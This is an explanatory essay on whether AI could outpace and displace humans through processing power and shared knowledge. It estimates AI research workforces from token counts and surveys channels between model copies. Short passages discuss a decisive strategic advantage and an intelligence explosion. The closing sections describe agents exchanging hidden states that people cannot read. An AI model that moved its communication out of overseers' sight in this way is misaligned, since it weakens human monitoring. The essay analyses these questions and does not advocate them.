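# Could AI outpace humans through processing power and information sharing, and would it quickly displace less capable agents?

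## What the claim says and the steps needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, so a company with enough hardware can run one faster, start thousands of copies of it, and pass on to all of them some of what one copy has learned. Nobody can do these things with people. Some forecasters infer that AI systems will soon do more intellectual work than humans do, that part of this work will go into building better AI, and that the resulting systems will quickly displace less capable agents, meaning people and older AI systems. Displacement here covers the loss of work, resources and influence.

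### Good's argument of 1965

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic statement of this claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

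Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because having children is an easier way to get another human brain. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation for that figure. If an ultraintelligent machine cost a thousand times as much as an ordinary one, Bowden's objection would hold for a long time.

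This argument relies mostly on its definition, since a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity trivially beats everyone at designing machines. This does not imply that each new design will arrive sooner than the last, because good designs may get harder to find as fast as the designers get better. Good gave no rates that would settle the question. The paper's only dated forecast, that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, was wrong, but Good's guess that it would be a very large artificial neural network with a strong command of language looks fairly accurate today.

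### Where the advantage would come from

Good assumed the machine's superiority. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to explain what it would consist of, listing ten advantages available to digital minds, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

| Advantage | Kind | Bostrom's comparison |
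|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | Hardware | A neuron peaks at about 200 cycles a second, a microprocessor at about 2 billion |
| Internal communication | Hardware | Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, optical signals at 300 million |
| Number of components | Hardware | Skull size and energy needs hold the brain to just under 100 billion neurons; a computer can fill a warehouse |
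| Storage | Hardware | Human working memory holds four or five items at a time |
| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Hardware | Brains tire within hours and decay over decades |
| Editability | Software | Experimenters can change one parameter and observe the effect |
| Duplicability | Software | Exact copies can fill all the available hardware; a child starts with none of its parents' memories |
| Goal coordination | Software | A "copy clan" with a single goal avoids the conflicts of human groups |
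| Memory sharing | Software | A billion copies could synchronise every hour |
| New modules | Software | Designers could add special machinery for engineering, say, as the brain has for vision |

The ratio of ten million between a microprocessor and a neuron compares individual components. It does not measure how much faster an AI system thinks than a person, because a processor may need a vast number of cycles to do what many neurons do at once. Bostrom acknowledged in the same passage that the brain's total processing power still compared favourably with that of the computers of the day. Fast components do allow long chains of steps in which each depends on the one before. A brain can complete little more than a hundred such steps in a second, so it has to do many things in parallel.

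Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) had already sorted much of this material into four groups. The hardware advantages are faster serial processing, more parallel processing and more memory. The self-improvement advantages include better algorithms, new mental modules and adjustable motivation, which could let a mind avoid boredom. The co-operative advantages are copying, shared goals, clearer communication and the transfer of skills. The fourth group is human handicaps, such as reasoning errors caused by limited processing power, the habit of treating all other minds as human, and beliefs that people hold because they are socially useful.

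In Sotala's view, even a small speed advantage would matter, because a mind that ran 10% faster would gain more than an extra month over a year and would therefore outcompete an otherwise equal mind. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if the extra month of thinking decides the contest, and a mind that is waiting for a laboratory result may have no use for the extra time.

Extra processors help less reliably than extra speed. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among n processors, the whole job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as it would on one. If 90% of a job can be divided, a thousand processors finish it about 9.9 times as fast as one does, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. The usual reply, originally from the computer scientist John Gustafson, is that people with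 more processors take on larger problems, in which a larger share of the work can be divided.

Another objection, which Sotala credits to a 2010 paper by Bach, is that corporations and governments are already agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would only give us more of the same. Sotala answers that an organisation can add people but cannot make them think faster or redesign their minds, and that it loses efficiency as it grows. This answer seems fair, but it relies on digital minds having these advantages, and Sotala says explicitly that they might not. Copying requires enough hardware, and nearly all the advantages outside the hardware group require minds that are easy to understand and modify.

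### How a language model learns and runs

Bostrom and Sotala were writing about hypothetical machines, including software emulations of human brains. Today's leading AI systems are built around language models, and the advantages apply to them unevenly.

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. The model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. The network learns its weights from examples, so nobody has to write them by hand. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains, when the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. A language model's basic exercise is to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are the units the model reads and writes, and on average they are a little shorter than a word. After an enormous number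 of adjustments, the weights store what the model has learned. Developers then train it further for particular uses. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running the finished model is separate from training it and takes far less processing power. An operator loads the weights onto chips and supplies some text; the chips calculate the next token, add it to the text, and repeat. Each running instance is a copy, and all copies of a model start with identical weights. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so a copy has to work through them in order. Its serial speed is how fast it completes such sequential steps. Adding chips allows more copies to run but does much less to speed up any single copy. Developers call processing power compute and divide it between training models, running them and testing research ideas, so what goes to one use is not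 available for the others.

Duplicability therefore applies almost perfectly to language models. The developer pays for training once, and each further copy needs only hardware to run on. Raising a person is a new expense each time. Sotala put the cost of raising a child in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, and it may take two or three decades before the child can do productive work.

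Memory sharing carries over less well, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs. A copy holds what it learns during a task in the text it is working on, and other copies gain nothing from it unless someone stores it and passes it on or uses it for further training. Bostrom noted that swapping memories directly requires a standard format. Copies of one model share a format because their weights match number for number, but two different models do not. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made the matching weights of copies central to an argument that digital intelligence is superior.

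Editability is the most doubtful case. A developer can change any weight, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood. Sotala's picture of a mind that reads its own design documents and corrects its faults does not fit a system whose design is largely numbers that no one can fully interpret.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, gives an updated list of advantages that all grow with compute: speed of input and output, speed of internal processing, memory, the freedom to move between computers, exact copying, and the sharing of experience. It also notes drawbacks, such as that computers might need more energy than analogue hardware, which brains resemble more closely. Another comes from N. Lawrence, who argues that people form deep abstractions because they can take in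 and pass on so little information. If so, a machine that can take in and pass on far more might never acquire the same skill. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of those abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

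*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's estimate that a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times it could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is about right, since five hours at 10,000 times human speed amount to nearly six years of thought. But the rest of the world would not speed up. At 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take more than an hour to reach the carpet, and any experiment that depends on chemistry or human volunteers would seem slower in the same proportion.

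Adding more agents is only a limited substitute for making one agent faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times the normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. A group needs work that can be divided, and communication between its members adds overhead. It may combine varied knowledge and approaches, but copies of a single model get less of that benefit because they all start from the same weights.

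Processing power can deliver speed, if the hardware shortens the sequence of steps inside one copy, and it can deliver a collective by running more copies. Information sharing mainly improves the collective, by making it easier to coordinate and teach. Neither directly improves quality, since a thousand copies of a system that cannot follow a proof still cannot follow it. Developers can improve quality indirectly by using compute to train a better model, or by letting a model write out more intermediate steps before it answers, a method that has brought large gains in mathematics and coding. Bostrom also expected any one form of superintelligence to be able to create the others in time. That assumes research by fast or numerous minds succeeds, which is much of what is in dispute.

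### Outpacing, acceleration and displacement

Discussions of the forecast often conflate three conclusions: that AI will do more work than humans, that AI progress will accelerate, and that less capable agents will lose their place. The philosopher John Danaher drew similar distinctions in a commentary on Sotala's paper for the IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology. Danaher thought Sotala had made a reasonably powerful case for AI having decisive advantages over people, but found the links from those advantages to an intelligence explosion, or to doom, "a little sketchy". The advantages would have to be of the right kind, and the argument for doom also needs a premise about the machines' goals.

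AI could outpace human researchers without accelerating progress. In a hypothetical laboratory, 100 researchers took twelve months last year to produce one improvement to their AI model. This year the laboratory also runs copies of the model that match the output of 1,000 researchers, and the work is assumed to divide perfectly. AI now does ten times as much research as the staff, so it has outpaced them. But if the next improvement is eleven times as hard as the last, the combined workforce, equivalent to 1,100 researchers, still needs twelve months, and progress has not accelerated.

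Now suppose the next improvement needs only 275 researcher-years. It arrives in three months, so progress has sped up. For the acceleration to continue, each improvement must increase the workforce by more than the next one increases the difficulty. In the strict mathematical sense, an explosion means that growth approaches a vertical line in finite time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this also requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero, however large the improvements become.

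We can't tell from the example what happens to the 100 researchers. The laboratory might dismiss them, or keep them to choose projects and take responsibility for the results. It might also keep the older model if it handles routine work more cheaply. Good raised the possibility that the human race would "become redundant", but as a separate worry that the explosion argument doesn't support.

Displacement can also happen without acceleration. A translation program that never improves again may still take a translator's customers. Sotala similarly argued that digital minds that develop over years or decades could be dangerous too, for instance if they stayed weak for a long time and then gained suddenly from a hardware breakthrough. Evidence against an explosion counts against the forecast of rapid and general displacement, which relies on AI systems pulling far ahead in a short time, but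 it doesn't show that everyone's position is safe.

### The estimates, in order

Anyone who wants to judge that forecast has to estimate:

1. how many copies the available compute can run, how fast each one works, and how many human researchers they would match;
2. how much of what one copy learns reaches the others, and at what cost;
3. how much faster research goes with a workforce of that size, when experiments need compute and some steps have to wait for others;
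4. whether each round of progress makes the next one quicker, and how well the answer fits the acceleration that people have measured so far;
5. whether more capable systems would in fact take over the work and resources of people and older AIs, and how soon;
6. whether one system could pull so far ahead of all the rest as to dominate them, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

If an early step in this list falls short, it limits every later one. Suppose a forecaster expects enough AI copies to match a million researchers, but the hardware supports only enough to match a thousand. Even perfect sharing then pools only the work of a thousand, research speeds up only by what a thousand can contribute, and any feedback loop starts from that lower level. If compute keeps growing, the forecaster may still be right about the outcome, but will have to give a later date.

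## Estimating how many AI workers existing computers could run, and how fast

The effective workforce of a group of AI copies is the number of human researchers whose output the copies would match. Forecasters usually estimate it with one division:

effective workforce = tokens a developer can generate per day ÷ tokens that match one researcher-day

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, did this for a single company. The paper has 22 authors, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, or ten trillion. For the tokens in a researcher-day they used a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The division gives

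10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per researcher-day, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers today.

The estimate is for a system that nobody has built yet, one that does expert research with the same computing power as today's models. The benchmark figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it averages the tokens that models wrote during a run and counts eight hours of failed work as much as eight hours of successful work.

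### Where the token counts come from

Chan and colleagues took their method from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2025. Epoch AI estimated the supply of tokens in two ways. Its hardware estimate started from OpenAI's total compute, equal to about 1.1 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip). OpenAI used about 44% of that, equal to 480,000 chips, to run models for users. Chips running models achieve only a fraction of their peak rate. After allowing for this, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough compute for 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so this compute could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

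The other estimate started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to about 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message. Adding a quarter for software developers who pay to use the models directly brings the total to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

Estimating how many tokens equal a person's working day was much harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, and on that basis OpenAI could have run 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also looked at software tasks that the evaluator METR had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could have run 2.4 to 24 million workers.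 Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Other estimates of the tokens in a working day are higher than Chan and colleagues' half a million. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) allows each AI worker 57.6 million output tokens a month, which over 160 working hours is 100 tokens a second, or 2.9 million a day. It estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, but one of its methods counts only the work that AI companies' revenue would pay for, which may be less than the hardware could do. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* suggests watching whether future systems can stay within the low millions or low tens of millions of tokens per human workday.

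With the supply held at ten trillion tokens a day, the choice of this one figure changes the answer a thousandfold:

| Tokens per workday | Basis | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Low end for Chan and colleagues | 200 million |
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 42 million |
| 500,000 | Central figure for Chan and colleagues | 20 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million | GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 1.3 to 12.5 million |
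| 2.9 million | 100 tokens a second for eight hours | 3.5 million |
| 5 million | High end for Chan and colleagues | 2 million |
| 50 million | A hundred times the central figure | 200,000 |

METR's tasks seem the best guide of these because people have been timed on them, so we can compare the tokens used with hours of human work. But multiplying the tokens for an hour's work by eight assumes that a day-long task is the same as eight one-hour tasks in a row. A few million workers is still a very large number, and is probably a safer central estimate than 20 million.

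The figures above cover only OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If everyone else's chips did the same work as OpenAI's, the worldwide total would be seven to ten times OpenAI's.

### Trading numbers for speed

Ten trillion tokens a day is about 116 million a second, which a developer can spread over many slow copies or concentrate on fewer fast ones. If each copy writes 100 tokens a second around the clock, the supply is enough for about 1.2 million copies. That speed is illustrative, but Tech Edition (2025) reported it per user for an open-weight OpenAI model on Nvidia chips. Each copy would write 8.64 million tokens a day, or about 17 researcher-days of work at 500,000 tokens per researcher-day. The same compute could therefore run either 20 million workers at human speed or 1.2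 million at about 17 times human speed.

The factor of 17 overstates how fast the copy thinks. It does a researcher's eight-hour day of work in 5,000 seconds (83 minutes), about six times human speed. The remaining factor of three comes from its working 24 hours a day instead of eight.

Research also involves waiting. If a task requires 83 minutes of writing and a four-hour experiment, the copy takes nearly five and a half hours, and its speed advantage over a person working an eight-hour day falls from about six times to one and a half. The chips can run other copies in the meantime, so waiting slows each worker but doesn't reduce the number of workers very much.

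Running fewer copies of a model on a chip does not make each copy proportionally faster, because the chip has to read the model's weights from its memory to produce a token. One reading yields a single token if the chip is serving one copy, but 300 tokens if it is serving 300 copies at once. Tech Edition reported Nvidia figures of 30,000 tokens a second per chip and 100 per user, which imply about 300 copies per chip. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that a chip's total output is highest when it serves many requests together.

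A developer that wants very fast copies therefore has to run them in smaller groups, and gets fewer tokens overall. Suppose, hypothetically, that doubling the speed to 200 tokens a second reduces total output by a third. Each copy would then do about 35 researcher-days of work a day, but there would be fewer than 400,000 copies, and together they would do the work of about 13 million researchers instead of 20 million. The extra speed might still be worth the lost output for work that has to happen in order, since adding more workers in parallel also has limits.

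Long tasks make the trade-off worse because an agent's earlier work takes up memory, so fewer copies can share a chip. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI hardware, notes that coding agents routinely keep more than 100,000 tokens of earlier work in context. Epoch AI acknowledged that a more sophisticated estimate would model memory directly.

### Neurons, transistors and the speeds models reach

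Bostrom notes that a microprocessor runs ten million times faster than a neuron and that light travels 2.5 million times faster than a nerve signal. These ratios suggest a far greater speed advantage than the rate at which models produce tokens does. If thinking speed rose in proportion to clock speed, a model would finish a researcher's day of work in three thousandths of a second, but at 100 tokens a second it takes 83 minutes.

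A chip's clock speed is a misleading guide to how fast it can run an AI worker. At 100 tokens a second per copy, a chip running at two billion cycles a second goes through 20 million cycles for each token a copy produces. Each token takes that long partly because it requires so much arithmetic and partly because the chip has to wait for data from memory. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion of its weights for each token. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so if each weight takes up one byte, it can read that many weights only 11 to 67 times a second, however fast its clock runs.

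Developers can get around this limit by splitting the model across many chips, each of which reads a part of it, although the chips then have to exchange results at every layer. They can also have a small model predict the next few tokens and the large one check them all in one pass. Neither method makes a model faster than a human by anything close to the ratio of transistor speed to neuron speed. Human thought at 380 words a minute comes to about 8 tokens a second, so a copy running at 100 tokens a second is about 12 times as fast by word count, and about six times as fast by Chan and colleagues' measure of work done. The speeds of transistors and neurons are better evidence of what physics would allow some future design to do than of how fast current models can work.

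A different hardware argument is based on total processing power. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a common but very uncertain guess, then OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day could run only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is 70 times as large.

Writing at the speed of human thought, GPT-5 would use roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than the brain's supposed total. The brain may spend most of its processing power on things a desk job doesn't need, such as balance and vision, or GPT-5 may do less thinking per word than a person does. Results on METR's tasks suggest that the second explanation accounts for some of the gap, since GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person would think while doing them. I would put little weight on the brain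 comparison because it depends on a guess about biology, while the token method at least starts from work that models have done.

### What could shrink the workforce

Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's models. Such systems could cost far more, because developers often get better work from a larger model or from one that reasons longer before answering. If a researcher-day costs 100 times as much, the estimate falls from 20 million researchers to 200,000, with a range of 20,000 to 2 million. The central figure would still be about 20 times the combined staff of all the frontier labs, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10,000 people, not all of them researchers.

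How fast each copy works depends on why the extra compute is needed. If the model is bigger and each token takes 100 times the compute, the developer can run only about 12,000 copies, but each still does 17 researcher-days of work a day, provided the hardware can keep up 100 tokens a second. If the model is the same size but has to write 100 times as many tokens, one after another, the developer can still run 1.2 million copies, but each needs almost six days of continuous writing to do what a researcher does in one. The effective workforce is 200,000 in both cases, so a forecast that relies on speed must also estimate how fast each copy works.

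The division also treats researchers as interchangeable. Chan and colleagues concede that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Whether they can depends on the problem. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right idea, 20 million copies working independently will produce about 20 successes. Somebody then has to pick those 20 out of 20 million attempts, which is easy if a computer can check the answer and close to hopeless if judging an idea takes as much skill as having it. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not really independent.

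Current models fall short on quality. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Kelly Hong tested six of them on real tasks from the group's own work, and none met its standard for employees. Epoch AI's count of 7 million workers applied only to tasks that AI could already do, and the group warned against reading it as 7 million jobs. However, as Chan and colleagues point out, if quality matters this much, a better model adds more to the effective workforce than the simple sum implies.

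Customers are already using most of the tokens in the calculation, because Epoch AI's usage estimate consisted of messages to ChatGPT users and work for paying developers. If OpenAI kept a tenth of the supply for its own research, the 20 million would fall to 2 million, and if costs were also 100 times higher, to 20,000. Spare capacity may also be scarce, because Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

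A company could turn customers away if it thought the AI researchers it could run instead were worth more than the lost revenue. It could also take compute from training and experiments, but then the new researchers would have less to work with. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much compute a company would divert. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report more about how they run their research, including how they divide spending between human staff, experiments and AI labour.

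### How the workforce grows without new chips

If developers find a way to run an equally capable model on half the compute, they can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. A hundredfold cost penalty would disappear in about two years at the slowest of these rates and about eight months at the fastest.

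However, part of the fall comes from better hardware. Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial fraction to software but do not give the split. If software and hardware each accounted for a threefold fall per year, software alone would take a little over four years to remove the hundredfold penalty on existing chips. The savings also apply to a fixed level of ability, and a developer may prefer to use them to run a more capable model at the same cost as the old one.

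New chips add to this growth. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. Li's index accounts for memory and communication between chips, so the difference mostly reflects hardware better suited to agents. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate, 20 million workers would become 92 million within a year, not counting any improvements in software efficiency.

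Better training methods help in another way, by letting a developer reach a given ability with less training compute, or a greater ability with the same amount. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast these methods improve. They put models on a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate is very uncertain, because k varied so much between the three model families that the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

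According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capabilities had come from better algorithms and not only from more compute. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than a fifth of the roughly 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI had estimated for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. McCandlish still described compute as an important foundation for AI research and development.

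Under a common rule of thumb, cutting the compute needed for training to a sixth would let the same computers run about 2.4 times as many workers. The rule is that developers with more training compute increase the size of the model and the amount of training data in equal proportion. If they need only a sixth of the compute, the model shrinks by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six, and the compute needed for each token falls by about the same factor. A year of progress in training would then turn 20 million workers into about 49 million of the same ability. The developer could instead use the same amount of training compute as before to get a more capable model, but nobody knows how to convert the extra capability into a number of researchers.

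These rates may also depend on training runs continuing to grow. Some improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low. With a fixed stock of chips, algorithms could therefore improve more slowly than the historical record suggests. Davidson (2026) accepts this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but expects the effect to be small, guessing that AI companies measure their progress every few months, over which time the scale of training changes little. This reasoning applies less well to the sixfold estimate, which Ho and colleagues drew from public models released over several years. They assumed the rate was the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

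## Estimating how well AIs can share what they know

A workforce of several million AI copies would be much more useful if each copy could use what the others had learned. Human researchers share knowledge by talking, writing and teaching, and passing on anything difficult can take years. Geoffrey Hinton thinks digital minds can share knowledge so efficiently that they may soon be much more intelligent than people.

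### Identical copies and averaged updates

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton argues that digital hardware lets AIs share what they learn. Manufacturers make digital chips so precisely that a program runs the same way on any of them, so one set of weights can run on thousands of machines at once and survives when any of them breaks. Each of these thousands of identical copies can read different data and calculate how its weights should change. The copies then average these changes and all apply the average, so every copy benefits from data that only one of them has seen. According to Hinton, this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

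People cannot average what they know, because each person's knowledge depends on the wiring of their own brain. A teacher can only say or do things, and pupils have to adjust their own brains until they can do something similar. In his lectures, Hinton estimates that a typical sentence carries about 100 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

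Developers already use averaging to train large models. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and reads its own batch of text. For every weight, the copy calculates a gradient, a number that describes how a small change in that weight would affect the copy's errors. With n copies, each weight w then becomes

w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

where g₁ is the first copy's gradient, and so on, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a weight stands at 0.500, and one copy's batch calls for a change of +0.004 while another's calls for −0.002. The average is +0.001, so both copies move to 0.501 and are identical again before the next batch.

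If the batches are of equal size, the average of the gradients is exactly the gradient that a single machine would have calculated from all the text together. A thousand copies that average after every step are therefore one model that reads a thousand times as fast. If the copies instead train separately for a long time, such as each on a different subject, they drift apart, and the average of their weights may be worse than any of them. But they don't always need to exchange after every step. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, eight groups of chips trained for about 500 steps between exchanges and did as well as groups that exchanged after every step.

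Reading faster also brings diminishing returns, since beyond a certain number of copies the extra gradients mostly repeat information from the others. Averaging pools only what the copies found in their data, so if the answer to a scientific question is in none of the data, somebody still has to do the experiment. Nathan Gardels therefore went much further than the argument supports when he summarised a lecture by Hinton at Oxford for the magazine Noema and wrote of an "ever-compounding acquisition of virtual omniscience".

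### Forty seconds or 13,000 years

The difference in raw speed between machines and people is enormous. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up

10^12 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits.

A 400-gigabit link, of the kind that connects machines in a data centre, carries 4 × 10^11 bits a second and would send the whole model in 40 seconds. Linguists who compared 17 languages in 2019 found that speech conveys about 39 bits a second. At that rate the same transfer would take

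1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 39 ≈ 4.1 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 13,000 years of talking without a break. The link is about ten billion times as fast.

But the calculation measures the size of a file, which is a poor guide to what the receiver gains from it, so it doesn't show that AIs share knowledge ten billion times as well as people do. Sending the model to a machine that already has it takes just as many bits and adds no knowledge. Developers can often store each weight in 8 bits with little loss of ability, so half the bits in the example carried hardly any knowledge. An uncompressed update to all the weights is also the same size whether a copy has learned one fact or a million.

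Suppose one copy discovers that a certain program crashes when it opens an empty file. It can write this down in about 20 tokens, or at most about 300 bits, and any other copy that reads the note can act on it immediately. A full weight update would take about 50 billion times as many bits, and training on a single example might not be enough for the model to retain the fact. The note can be this short because the reader already knows what a program, a crash and an empty file are. Human teachers also rely on what their students already know and don't have to transmit an entire brain, so the 13,000-year figure is misleading.

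Copying weights has an advantage for knowledge that nobody can put into a few sentences, such as a sense of which proof strategies are likely to lead nowhere. A new copy has all of the original's skill within a minute, whereas a human apprentice may need ten years to match a master. Hinton's comparison is most convincing as an estimate of how long it takes to produce a second expert, and much less so as an estimate of how quickly an existing expert can tell colleagues what happened today.

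### Four channels between copies

Copies of an AI can share knowledge in at least four ways: by copying weights, averaging updates, writing text, or sending each other their internal states, which are the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it reads and writes. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods of the last kind and estimates how much information a token can carry compared with an internal state.

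| Channel | Capacity | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | A trillion-weight model in 40 seconds | Overwrites anything the receiver had learned in its own weights |
| Averaging updates | An update stays the same size however many copies contribute | The networks must match and must not drift far apart |
| Text and files | About 15 bits per token at most | Somebody must write the text, and readers must find it |
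| Internal states | About 40,000 bits per state, counting raw storage | The receiver usually needs special training or a translator, and people cannot read the message |

At 100 tokens a second, text can carry up to 1,500 bits a second, roughly 40 times the rate of speech. Reading is the more serious limit. Suppose each of the 1.2 million fast copies that OpenAI might run wrote one 1,000-token note a day. The notes would total 1.2 billion tokens. For every copy to read all of them would mean reading 1.4 × 10^15 tokens a day, about 140 times the ten trillion tokens a day that OpenAI can generate. Reading a token takes less compute than writing one, but the saving probably isn't large enough to close the gap. A billion tokens is also far more than current models can take in at once.

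AIs that share a library of notes therefore have to choose what to read, as people do in a human library. Averaging avoids this problem by compressing every copy's lessons into one update, but that makes it hard to tell which copy contributed what, or to remove a lesson that turns out to be wrong.

### Exchanging internal states

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. To write each token of a message, the model reduces its final hidden state to one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, which discards the alternatives and how likely each one was. Sending the hidden state directly would keep that information. By Liu's figures, a hidden state can store more than 2,500 times as much information as a token, although much of what it stores may be of no use to the receiver.

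*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with a system called Interlat. One model plans a task and sends its hidden states to another, which has learned to interpret them and carries out the plan. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a receiver with 7 billion weights succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 64.3% when it got the plan as text and 62.1% when it got no plan. On unfamiliar tasks, its lead over text shrank to three percentage points. Interlat also beat text on mathematics problems, by 36.9% to 34.4%, but a model simply trained on complete written solutions scored 38.4%. The larger gain was in speed, since compressing the message to as few as eight hidden states made communication up to 24 times faster, with competitive results.

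Other systems exchange a model's cache, the numbers it saves about each token so it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) describes one such system, Cache-to-Cache, which trains an adapter to translate one model's cache for another. Both models must read the same input because the adapter matches their caches token by token. This is a severe restriction, since colleagues mostly need to hear about things they haven't read. For two models with about 1.1 billion weights in total, the adapter takes up 956 megabytes.

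Rossi and colleagues built Latent Cache Flow and compared it with Cache-to-Cache on four multiple-choice tests. The receiving model averaged 23.6% alone, 29.1% with Cache-to-Cache and 32.9% with the best version of Latent Cache Flow, whose adapter was about a ninth the size of Cache-to-Cache's. They then extended the method to models that had read different things. Two copies of a model each got five paragraphs, and answering a question generally required one paragraph from each set. The receiver gave exactly the right answer 20.5% of the time when the other copy sent up to 200 tokens of text, and 25.3% when it sent a summary of its cache. With the summary, the receiver also began answering in 48 milliseconds instead of 410.

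This comparison probably makes the cache look better than it is. The researchers trained the adapter on questions from the same collection but gave the copies no such training in writing text messages. A copy that read all ten paragraphs itself got only 16.8% right, which is hard to explain if the adapter only delivered the missing information. The adapter probably also taught the receiver how to answer this kind of question.

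Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, avoided adapters by using only pairs of models that were identical or had been adapted from the same original. One model read a document and passed the cache from some of its layers to the other, which had only the question. With as little as 30% of the layers, the receiver did about as well as a model that had both the document and the question. Text messages did much worse on long documents, partly because the sender had to write them without knowing the question.

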